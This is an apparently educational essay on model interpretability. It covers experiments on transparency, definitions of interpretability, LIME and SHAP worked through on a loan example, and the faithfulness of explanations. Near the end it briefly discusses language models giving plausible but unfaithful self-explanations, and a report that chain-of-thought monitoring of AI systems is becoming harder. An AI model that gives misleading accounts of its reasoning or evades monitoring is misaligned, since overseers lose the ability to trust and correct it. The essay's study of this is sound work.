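Some critics want developers to use only transparent models where the stakes are high. Part of the appeal is the expectation that people who can follow a model will notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this expectation in four experiments with 3,800 lay people.

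Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied only how they presented it. Some people saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others a model with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

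The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though copying the model would have made everyone more accurate on ordinary apartments.

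The last two apartments were included to test whether people would follow the model when its prediction was wrong. The first was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million to the price for the bathrooms alone because it did not account for the unusual combination. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people with a black box did. The second was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights again made worse estimates than people with a black box, and people with no model made the best estimates.

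A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave similar results. In both experiments, people found the eight-feature model with visible weights the hardest to simulate, even harder than the black-box models, so showing people more of a model can evidently make them less able to predict it.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This suggested that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. To test this, the researchers showed half of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights but no warning again corrected the model less than those who saw a black box. When the warning appeared, both groups corrected the model more and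 did not differ significantly.

The researchers ran large experiments and registered their main hypotheses in advance, but they tested one kind of model on one task. Participants received a flat fee, so they had little to gain from careful checking. The researchers also note that they designed the traps after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Transparency did therefore help people find the fault, but they were experts who were looking for it.

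Later experiments have used additive models, which lay people can read as one curve per feature. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 percent did so after seeing its curves and 60.2 percent without them. Average errors were 109 and 116 bicycles, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a modest benefit is still possible, because the researchers calculate that detecting an effect on accuracy this small would have required about 1,300 participants.

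Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested whether people can find a transparent model's faults. They trained an additive model on too little data, so that it learned implausible patterns such as higher bicycle demand in strong wind. They told 42 participants that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves and gave them feedback on 16 practice cases. On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 bicycles, against 121 for the model alone. But when asked to choose from six options where the model went most wrong, participants were right only 33 percent of the time (chance is 17 percent). They may have improved on the model mainly by using the feedback and what they already knew about cycling. No group used a black-box model, so the experiment cannot separate these influences from the effect of seeing the curves. The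 researchers plan to add such a group to their full study.

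## Whether interpretability depends on the audience

In the apartment-price experiments, people found the same eight-feature model harder to predict when they could see its weights. This raises the question of whether interpretability is a property of the model alone, like a book's length, or also depends on the person using it, like a book's difficulty.

### A property of the model or a relation to a user

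Gambhir and colleagues lean towards the first answer. They call interpretability "primarily a feature of the form" of a model, rather than of its particular numbers. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if gravity were ten times stronger, and the invented lender's formula would be no harder to follow if it were 12 + 18L + 9D + 33LD. They rank short formulas as the most interpretable models, followed by simple methods such as decision trees, then large neural networks.

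Gambhir and colleagues rank models whose owners give users no access at the very bottom. This placement depends on access rather than form, so a secret two-line formula would rank below a published network with a billion weights. They also call interpretability subjective, since the designer or user decides what they can interpret. They therefore do not hold that a model is equally interpretable to everyone. Form still seems to explain much of the difference in interpretability between models for a given reader who has access to them, which helps a developer who has to choose a model before knowing who will read it.

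*Foundations of Interpretable Models* defines interpretability relative to a user. It compares two ways of getting from a case to an answer. The first runs the model and translates its output into the user's words. The second translates the inputs into the user's words and lets the user work out the answer. If both always give the same result, the model is interpretable to that user.

The paper's example uses pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in various colours. An unknown model receives two numbers for each picture and outputs a third. Somebody suggests that the first number means "the digit is one", the second "it is red" and the output "it is even". For a picture with inputs 0 and 0, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". Translating the inputs first gives "not one, not red", so the digit must be zero, and anyone who knows that zero is even reaches the same answer.

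Similarly, a loan officer who believes that the lender's model refuses only people with both a late payment and high debt will correctly predict its decisions for all four groups. An applicant who believes that it refuses everyone with a late payment and no one else will be wrong only about people with a late payment and low debt. The definition allows degrees, so the model is completely interpretable to the loan officer and partly interpretable to the applicant. The definition also implies, as the paper acknowledges, that any model is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user.

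Checking the lender's model takes four comparisons. A model with 100 yes-or-no features, such as the pixels of a tiny black-and-white picture, would take 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons, or about 10³⁰. The paper's remedy is to compare a few concepts that the user already has, such as "red", instead of pixels. This works only if the output depends on those concepts alone.

One objection is that the user's answers can match the model's even when the user has misunderstood the inputs. Suppose the applicant swaps the labels, reading L as high debt and D as a late payment. The lender refuses only people with both, so the applicant still predicts all four decisions correctly. But the applicant would mistake somebody with only a late payment for somebody with only high debt. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives a similar case, with the labels for zero and one reversed, and concedes that choosing the right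 translation takes additional information.

The definition is also unclear about what the user should reason about. In the digit example, people use their own knowledge of numbers. If doctors used their own judgement of how urgently an asthmatic with pneumonia needs care, they would disagree with the model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. The model would then count as less interpretable in the cases where reading it was most useful. The definition works better if users have to predict what the model will do, whether or not they agree with it. But by that standard, a language model that ranks posts by writing quality is largely interpretable to lay people who can predict its rankings but know nothing about how it works, and Lipton would not call that transparency.

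*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by describing the user in more detail. The user has a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. To be interpretable to this user, a model must apply each word as the user does, which rules out swapped labels. Its output must depend only on things the user has words for, and the model must combine them in ways the user can work through. This last requirement excludes a rule with a thousand parts, even if each part is clear.

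Barbiero and colleagues built language models on these principles that performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how models are designed. Gambhir and colleagues consider a trade-off fundamental, because a simple form can express fewer patterns. Part of this disagreement comes from their definitions. A simple form does limit what a model can fit, but a user with a richer vocabulary can follow a more complex model.

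The relational view would be hard to defend if all readers ranked models in the same order of interpretability, because mentioning the user would then add nothing. Opposite rankings of the same two models by readers with different training would count against the view that interpretability lies in a model's form. The apartment experiments already count somewhat against that view, since the way the researchers presented a model changed how well people could predict its output.

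### Defining interpretability by tests with people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". The definition leaves open what counts as understandable, and they propose to find out by experiment. They complain that researchers had been relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", which gives no way to compare two models that both look reasonable. They distinguish three levels of evaluation, which might look like this for the lender.

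| Evaluation | Who takes part | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Loan officers doing their real job | Do they catch more wrong decisions with the explanation than without it? |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Can they predict the decision on a new applicant, or say what would change it? |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Does the explanation mention fewer features than its rivals? |

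An application-grounded test gives the best evidence because it measures how well the explanation serves its purpose, but it is expensive, especially if the participants are doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with those that people give one another for the same task, since a model's explanation might be better than none but worse than a colleague's.

The experiment by Slack and colleagues, in which people worked through small models by hand, was human-grounded. Another human-grounded test is to show people two explanations and ask which is better, but this may only measure which one they like. Functionally-grounded tests need no participants, so they are the cheapest. They are most appropriate once someone has shown in experiments with people that the quantity they measure correlates with understanding.

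Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to claim only what their tests support. A developer who has only counted the features in an explanation can claim that it is short, but not that borrowers understand it. Few of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined included a study with users, so most have no direct evidence about what people understood.

A result from one audience may not hold for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that experience affects how people group information, so a clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions while a lay person sees two unrelated items. They suggest that experts may even prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. This is only a hypothesis, but if confirmed, it would count against the view that interpretability lies in a model's form. The time available also matters, since a doctor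 at a bedside may have a minute and a scientist several days.

They propose to find out which of these factors matter by building a large table of methods and real tasks and recording how well each method works for each task. Every entry would need its own experiment, so the proposal doesn't give a definition of "interpretable" that anyone can apply today, but it does make claims about interpretability testable.

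### How people explain things to one another

Developers can test whether an explanation worked, but they need another way to decide what to try. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) looked to philosophy and psychology for guidance, surveying more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Miller thinks that developers have relied too much on their own intuitions about good explanations, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person.

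Everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which philosophers call the foil. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods from their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, "it has eight legs, and beetles have six" is enough, even if the eyes and wings also contributed to the label.

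The right answer depends on the foil even when the decision stays the same. Suppose the refused applicant has a sister who also made a late payment but got a loan. If the applicant asks why the sister was approved and they were not, the answer is the applicant's high debt. If the applicant asks about a friend with high debt who got a loan, the answer is the late payment. The lender's formula supports both answers, but it does not show which one the applicant needs. People often leave the foil unstated, so whoever designs the explanation has to ask for it or guess. Miller also cites philosophers who argue that some of these questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity.

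Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect a complete list of causes, and the person explaining picks one or two, often the unusual ones. Statistics alone seldom satisfy people. A loan applicant who learns that 70 in 100 similar borrowers default will probably still ask why.

Finally, explanations are social, in that speakers adapt them to what the listener already knows. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was facing an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone they believed knew about either George or the circumstances of the fight. They tended to mention whatever that person didn't know.

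A complete account of a model can therefore be a poor explanation. Suppose a lender used 50 features and sent every refused applicant all 50 weights. The letter would be accurate, but applicants would have to work out which features set them apart from people who got loans. Miller argues that listing all the causes does not by itself explain the decision, and that most lay users could not interpret the causes however the developer displayed them.

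Extra detail can also lead people to give less weight to the details that matter. Miller reports experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about David predicted higher grades for 3 hours, and lower grades for 31 hours, than those who knew only the hours. Apparently they assumed that nobody would mention the other facts unless they were relevant. The effect disappeared in a later study when researchers told participants that the facts had been picked at random. Similarly, a refused applicant who reads 50 weights may underrate the two that decided the outcome.

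Miller's account is also risky because the person explaining a decision can select the causes that suit them. Miller notes that this person may want to persuade while the listener wants to understand, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. It would be unwise to let a lender decide when that applies. The research shows what people find natural in an explanation, but they sometimes need something else to challenge a decision.

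### O'Neill and Nguyen on transparency

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a related worry about human institutions in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002. People usually assume that transparency increases trust, but O'Neill argued that it can encourage deception, since those who expect the public to read their reports have a motive to be evasive. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, developed this into a longer argument with a worse conclusion. In outline, it runs:

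1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot follow many of the reasons that experts actually act on.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give justifications that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Some expert reasons, such as those behind a climate scientist's evaluation of a computer model, are fully explicit but take years of training to assess. Others are hard to put into words. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance, from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact together, that it needs urgent attention. Nguyen stresses that this isn't a claim about the public's intelligence, because every expert is a non-expert in nearly everything else.

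The distortion in the fourth premise can take several forms. O'Neill describes deception, in which experts act as before and invent reasons for the public. Nguyen adds that if overseers can check the reasons, experts may limit themselves to actions they can defend publicly, or even adopt the public's reasons as their own. Members of Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, which gives public money to artists, because plays it had supported sold too few tickets. The agency could respond by ruling out plays unlikely to sell well and choosing among the rest on artistic merit. Or it could start choosing plays for their expected ticket sales, which would make little use of its expertise in art.

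Nguyen would keep transparency, which also exposes corruption and bias, but weigh its benefits against this harm. The evidence comes mostly from cases where overseers imposed a simple numerical target, such as a charity's overhead costs or a law school's ranking. It is weaker evidence about occasional requests for an explanation, which may influence experts much less.

### What carries over to models

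Nguyen's argument is about people who know that others are judging them. The lender's formula gives the same score whether it is secret or published. But people build the model and write its explanations, and the pressure of being judged can affect them in all three ways.

Developers can deceive by writing explanations that sound acceptable, whatever the model computed. Lipton feared this when comparing explanations to the reasons colleges state for admissions. Developers can also limit themselves to models that are easy to defend. Suppose the lender removed the term 30LD because applicants found it confusing. The applicant in the example would then get the loan, although, if the original formula is right, 70 in 100 such borrowers default. The lender could also choose features because they sound reasonable in a refusal letter, even if other features predict better. Chatbots are closer to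 human experts in this respect, because developers can train them to give reasons that readers like.

The second premise applies differently to models. The paediatrician may be unable to state all the reasons for a judgement, but a developer can record every calculation in a model and let another expert repeat it. Opening a model to other experts is therefore easier than getting a paediatrician to spell out an intuition. Large models are still hard to follow because they have so many parts with no familiar meaning. But the complexity that lay people cannot follow may not be expertise. In the pneumonia network, some of it was probably the mistaken lesson about asthma.

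Nguyen discusses one model directly, COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and thinks transparency is especially justified there. Mistakes are very harmful, and developers have to make choices about fairness, in which they have no special expertise. For example, including information about defendants' social and economic status would improve the predictions but seems to conflict with equality before the law. The public has as much right to an opinion about that as the developers do.

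### Layers, teaching and intermediaries

One reply to Nguyen is that an explanation can have layers. The lender could send the applicant one sentence, answer further questions on request, and give the full formula to an auditor. This fits Miller's picture of explanation as a conversation. In the spider example, the user then asks how the program knows there are eight legs, and the program highlights them in the picture. With layers, experts would not have to put all their reasons in terms the public can follow. But the applicant cannot tell whether the sentence agrees with the formula, so someone else has to check.

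Another reply is to teach people enough to follow the real reasons. Almost anyone could learn the lender's formula in a few minutes, so the second premise is false for very small models, but it is much harder to deny for large ones. Nguyen points out that the public lacks time as well as expertise. Climate scientists couldn't teach everyone enough statistics and modelling to judge their work, and people would have to repeat the effort for every other field that affects them.

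That leaves intermediaries, such as regulators who inspect models on the public's behalf. Nguyen thinks this is often a good strategy, and that oversight by fellow experts does less damage than oversight by the public. But the public then has to decide whether to trust the regulators, who may favour the industry because they hope to work in it later. He finds some hope in an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Lay people can see that bridges stay up, so they have reason to trust engineers. Engineers trust materials scientists, who trust certain physicists, and so on into fields that lay people cannot judge.

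A similar chain for models would have to start from something lay people can judge. Lending partly provides this, since it is easy to see whether a borrower repaid, but nobody learns whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. Relying on intermediaries still seems the most promising of these replies for large models, because it doesn't require lay people to follow the whole model. For example, doctors and researchers discovered the asthma problem on behalf of patients who could not have been expected to look for it.

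### Thinking that one understands

People are often wrong about whether they have understood an explanation. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes how participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing their own explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

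This finding concerns people trying to write explanations, so it doesn't show that reading one makes them overconfident. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* comes closer, describing learners as particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, for example in an online video. They may follow what happens on the surface and assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

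People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a borrower who has learned to use the lender's online calculator might feel they understand the model.

A survey described in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* found a similar gap. More than 70 percent of participants thought they could explain climate change, but only about 41 percent could pick out the correct definition and explanation from the options. None of these studies tested explanations of machine-learning models, but they give good reason to doubt lay users' own reports that an explanation was clear. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the problem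 may grow as AI makes answers easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

Asking people to use what they have learned is safer. Miller describes the philosopher Douglas Walton's proposal to check understanding with new questions, as in an exam. The lender could ask the refused applicant what would happen if they paid off their debt and the late payment stayed on record. Their score would fall from 70 to 30 and the lender would accept them, but an applicant who has read only that the reasons were "a recent late payment and high debt" might well expect another refusal.

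## Explaining one classification after it is made

A lender that wants to tell the refused applicant more than "a recent late payment and high debt" could put a number on each reason. A feature attribution does this for every feature, giving each a share in one output. It is a post-hoc explanation, so the lender can produce it by running the model without understanding how it works. Lipton considers this an advantage because developers can keep an accurate black box. A counterfactual explanation, which is also post-hoc, states what would have had to be different for the output to change.

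### A simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may respond to small changes in one case almost as a linear model would, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

1. Describe the case as a list of things that are present, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image.
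2. Make many copies with some of these things removed at random, and run the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Pick at most K features and fit a linear model g to them, making Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, where f(z) is the black box's output.
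5. Report the weights of g.

The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read.

A miniature version for the lender's applicant needs only three cases. The applicant scores 70, the same person without the late payment scores 20, and the same person without high debt scores 30. One linear formula fits all three exactly:

−20 + 50L + 40D

The explanation is therefore 50 for the late payment and 40 for debt. The formula fails for somebody with neither problem, giving a risk of −20 percent where the lender's model gives 10. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this kind of failure because they only ask that an explanation match the model near the case. But somebody has to decide which cases count as near. If the person with neither problem counts as much as each of the other three, the best fit becomes 2.5 + 35L + 25D, and the number for the late payment drops from 50 to 35.

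LIME can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. People with no training in machine learning can see that these words have nothing to do with religion.

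Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has limits. A list of image patches cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their overall brown tint. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will match it. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies, though, and developers could show users that figure.

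### Dividing a score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP switches the features one at a time from baseline values to their values in the case being explained, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

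Suppose the baseline is a person with neither problem, who scores 10. Two features allow two orders.

| Order | Scores | Late payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 10, 30, 70 | 20 | 40 |
| High debt first | 10, 20, 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Average | | 35 | 25 |

The shares of 35 and 25 add up to 60, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. For n features, the share of feature i is

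φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to run, so SHAP programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

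Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties together. First, the shares and the baseline score add up to the output. Second, a feature that is absent from the case gets a share of zero. Third, if the developer changes the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share does not fall. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. In the lender's case, these weights make the linear formula exactly right for the applicant and the baseline, which gives 10 + 35L + 25D. That formula is 15 points too high for both people in between.

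The proof does not determine which baseline to use. If the baseline is a borrower with high debt and no late payment, the late payment gets 50 points and debt gets 0, because the applicant also has high debt. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output as the baseline. If the lender's four groups of borrowers were equally large, that average would be 32.5, and the late payment would get 21.25 points and debt 16.25.

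| Method | Late payment | High debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline with neither problem | 35 | 25 | 60 (70 − 10) |
| Shapley, baseline with high debt only | 50 | 0 | 50 (70 − 20) |
| Shapley, baseline of the average borrower | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 (70 − 32.5) |
| Linear fit to the three nearest cases | 50 | 40 | 90 |

### How an applicant might misread the numbers

Without the late payment, the applicant's risk would fall by 50 points, from 70 to 20, but an applicant who reads "late payment: 35 points" will naturally expect it to fall by 35. The same mistake about debt could discourage the applicant from paying it off. Suppose the lender refused everyone above 40 instead of 50. Paying off the debt would lower the risk to 30, and the lender would accept. An applicant who subtracted debt's 25 points from 70 would expect a risk of 45 and another refusal.

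The baseline with high debt only is riskier still. Its shares of 50 and 0 correctly explain why the lender refused this applicant but accepted a friend who also had high debt. In Miller's terms, the friend is the foil. But an applicant who doesn't know about the friend will read the 0 as meaning that debt is irrelevant, even though paying it off would be enough to get the loan.

LIME's 50 and 40 correctly give the effect of each change by itself, but they can't be added to give the effect of both, since their sum is more than the whole score. These difficulties all come from the extra 30 points for having both problems, which belong to neither feature alone. The Shapley shares of 35 and 25 split those points equally, while LIME's numbers count them twice. Each list is a correct answer to some question, but the applicant sees only the numbers and isn't told which question they answer.

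### Pictures and similar cases

For images, developers often use a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. The map shows the gradient, or slope, of the output with respect to each pixel. The lender's formula has slopes of 50 and 40 at the applicant's position, the same as in the miniature version of LIME. Lipton warns that such a map is valid only for the exact image, and that moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

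Another approach is to show the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the new one. In a neural network, a program can compare the numbers that the middle layers produce for each case and pick the closest matches. Lipton compares this to doctors who support a treatment by citing case studies. A loan officer might learn a lot from seeing ten similar borrowers and how many defaulted. The officer would still have to guess which features made the model treat them as similar.

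### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to the person receiving it. It can be one without the other. Suppose the pneumonia network had come with explanations. "Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would have puzzled most patients, but it was faithful, and someone checking the network would have needed it to find the fault. "Low risk, because the patient is young and breathing normally" would have sounded sensible and could have hidden the fault.

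Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, examined fifteen surveys of how researchers judge explanations. The surveys treated fidelity to the model and users' satisfaction as separate criteria, but none set a minimum acceptable level for either. Researchers can therefore choose which to measure and what level is good enough. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for fidelity. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, warn that explanations that match people's existing opinions can lead them to trust faulty models.

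According to Afroogh and colleagues, no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because it would then be equal to the model, and the model would not be a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and other critics use this argument against all post-hoc explanation. The argument rules out an explanation that is both complete and simple, but a partial explanation can still be accurate. For example, "Without the late payment, your score would be 20" can be exactly right even though it leaves out most of the lender's formula.

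### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

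The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was generally lower on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because each record had 20 features, which left more room to differ. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On images, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

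Another 25 people, researchers and practitioners, looked at pairs of explanations from the defendant data and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 33 percent of answers, they chose an explanation because they considered its method better in general, for example because its theory was sounder or its paper more recent. In 32 percent, they chose the one that fitted their intuition better, which is a choice by plausibility. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but the participants were specialists, and a loan applicant would have even less basis for choosing.

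Some disagreement between methods is to be expected, however. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of these methods, points out that many of them compute different quantities. It treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share a baseline and define the effect of removing a feature in the same way. The lender's example supports this, since all four rows of the table are correct. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured probably also arose because the methods compute different quantities. Such disagreement is harmless only to people who know what each method computes.

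Two LIME runs on the same applicant can also give different numbers, because LIME removes features at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's numbers for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

### What attributions can establish

Even a stable attribution from a known baseline may not answer the applicant's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. First, the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its effect were the whole model. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from the baseline to the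 case, have these properties.

The same explanation can fit two models in which paying off debt has opposite effects. Suppose two lenders score risk only by how much an applicant owes, and both use a person with no debt as the baseline. At both lenders, the risk is 10 for a person with no debt and 30 for an applicant who owes $20,000. At the first, it rises by 1 point for every $1,000 owed. At the second, it rises by 3 points for every $1,000 up to $10,000, then falls by 1 point for every $1,000 after that. For the applicant who owes $20,000, any method whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline must give debt 20 points at both lenders, because there is no other feature. But paying off $1,000 lowers the risk to 29 at the first lender and raises it to 31 at the second.

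Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. For any behaviour near the case and any share for the feature, a sufficiently flexible type of model, such as a neural network of reasonable size, includes some model that combines the two. Across all such models, a user who knows only the share therefore cannot do better than guessing whether raising the feature would raise the output, or change it at all. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

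Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether SHAP and other methods might do better on networks trained on real data. They used five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and two other methods that rely only on the model's behavior near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

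These results are a reason not to use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change, although 35 and 25 are still a fair division of 60 points. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers did this, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. That does not follow, because debt in the lender's example can have a share of 0 and still decide the outcome.

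Their alternative is to run the model again with the feature changed. In the lender's case, one run without the late payment gives the exact answer. Harder questions take many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, with over 90 percent reliability, could take about 20,000. An applicant can use this approach only if the lender lets them rerun the model, perhaps through an online calculator.

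*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) challenges the theorem by calling it unsurprising that a linear summary fails on a highly non-linear model. It also extends the theorem, offering a proof that attribution can fail on very simple functions if they contain a group of correlated features. The criticism seems unfair, because the counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are also simple, as the two lenders show. The paper's remedy, which scores groups of features as well as single ones, is more useful. For the lender, that could mean 20 points for the late payment, 10 for debt and 30 for having both. The applicant could then work out all four scores.

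*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful local explanations cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions, even when the person providing them is honest. Better presentation cannot help, because the explanation lacks the necessary information. It is therefore important to know how complex a model is before relying on an explanation of it, but a lay user is unlikely to know this.

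A lender might record two strongly correlated features, such as total debt and monthly repayments, and two equally accurate models might rely on different ones. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a ranking of the features by importance must either change or be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such circumstances, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. The lender could avoid the problem by declaring a tie, but the applicant would then not learn which feature mattered more.

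*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples of misleading SHAP scores for several types of model. It argues that SHAP's popularity, which keeps growing despite these problems, cannot replace rigour.

### Explanations in words

Written explanations raise a different problem, because a program can learn to write convincing reasons without using any information about how the decision was made. Lipton warned early on about a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another described its strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its own might be plausible without describing why the first model acted as it did. If the invented lender trained a program on old refusal letters in which loan officers had often written "insufficient income", the program might write that too, even though the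 lender's model does not use income.

A chatbot's explanation of its own answer may not match how it reached that answer either, because the model has learned from human text what a good reason sounds like. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls these self-explanations "questionably faithful" and says they are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice.

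Some evidence suggests that self-explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict a language model's answers better after reading its explanations of related answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model computed its answer, just as people can predict what some algorithms will do without knowing how they work.

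The results were much the same for the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Specialists use this reasoning to monitor AI systems, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also from 2026, used a more direct test. It asked language models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. That trend has to level off, because nine doublings would take any model past 100 percent. The leveling off may partly explain why *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no steady improvement with size once models were moderately capable. Larger models' edits also overlapped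 more with the words that people had marked as important, so faithfulness and plausibility rose together in this study.

A lay user can try the same test. For example, someone who asked a chatbot about a rash could ask which detail would have changed its answer, then start a new conversation with that detail changed. Answers vary from one run to the next, so they would need to repeat both versions several times before drawing a conclusion.

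## Explaining why a clustering put cases together

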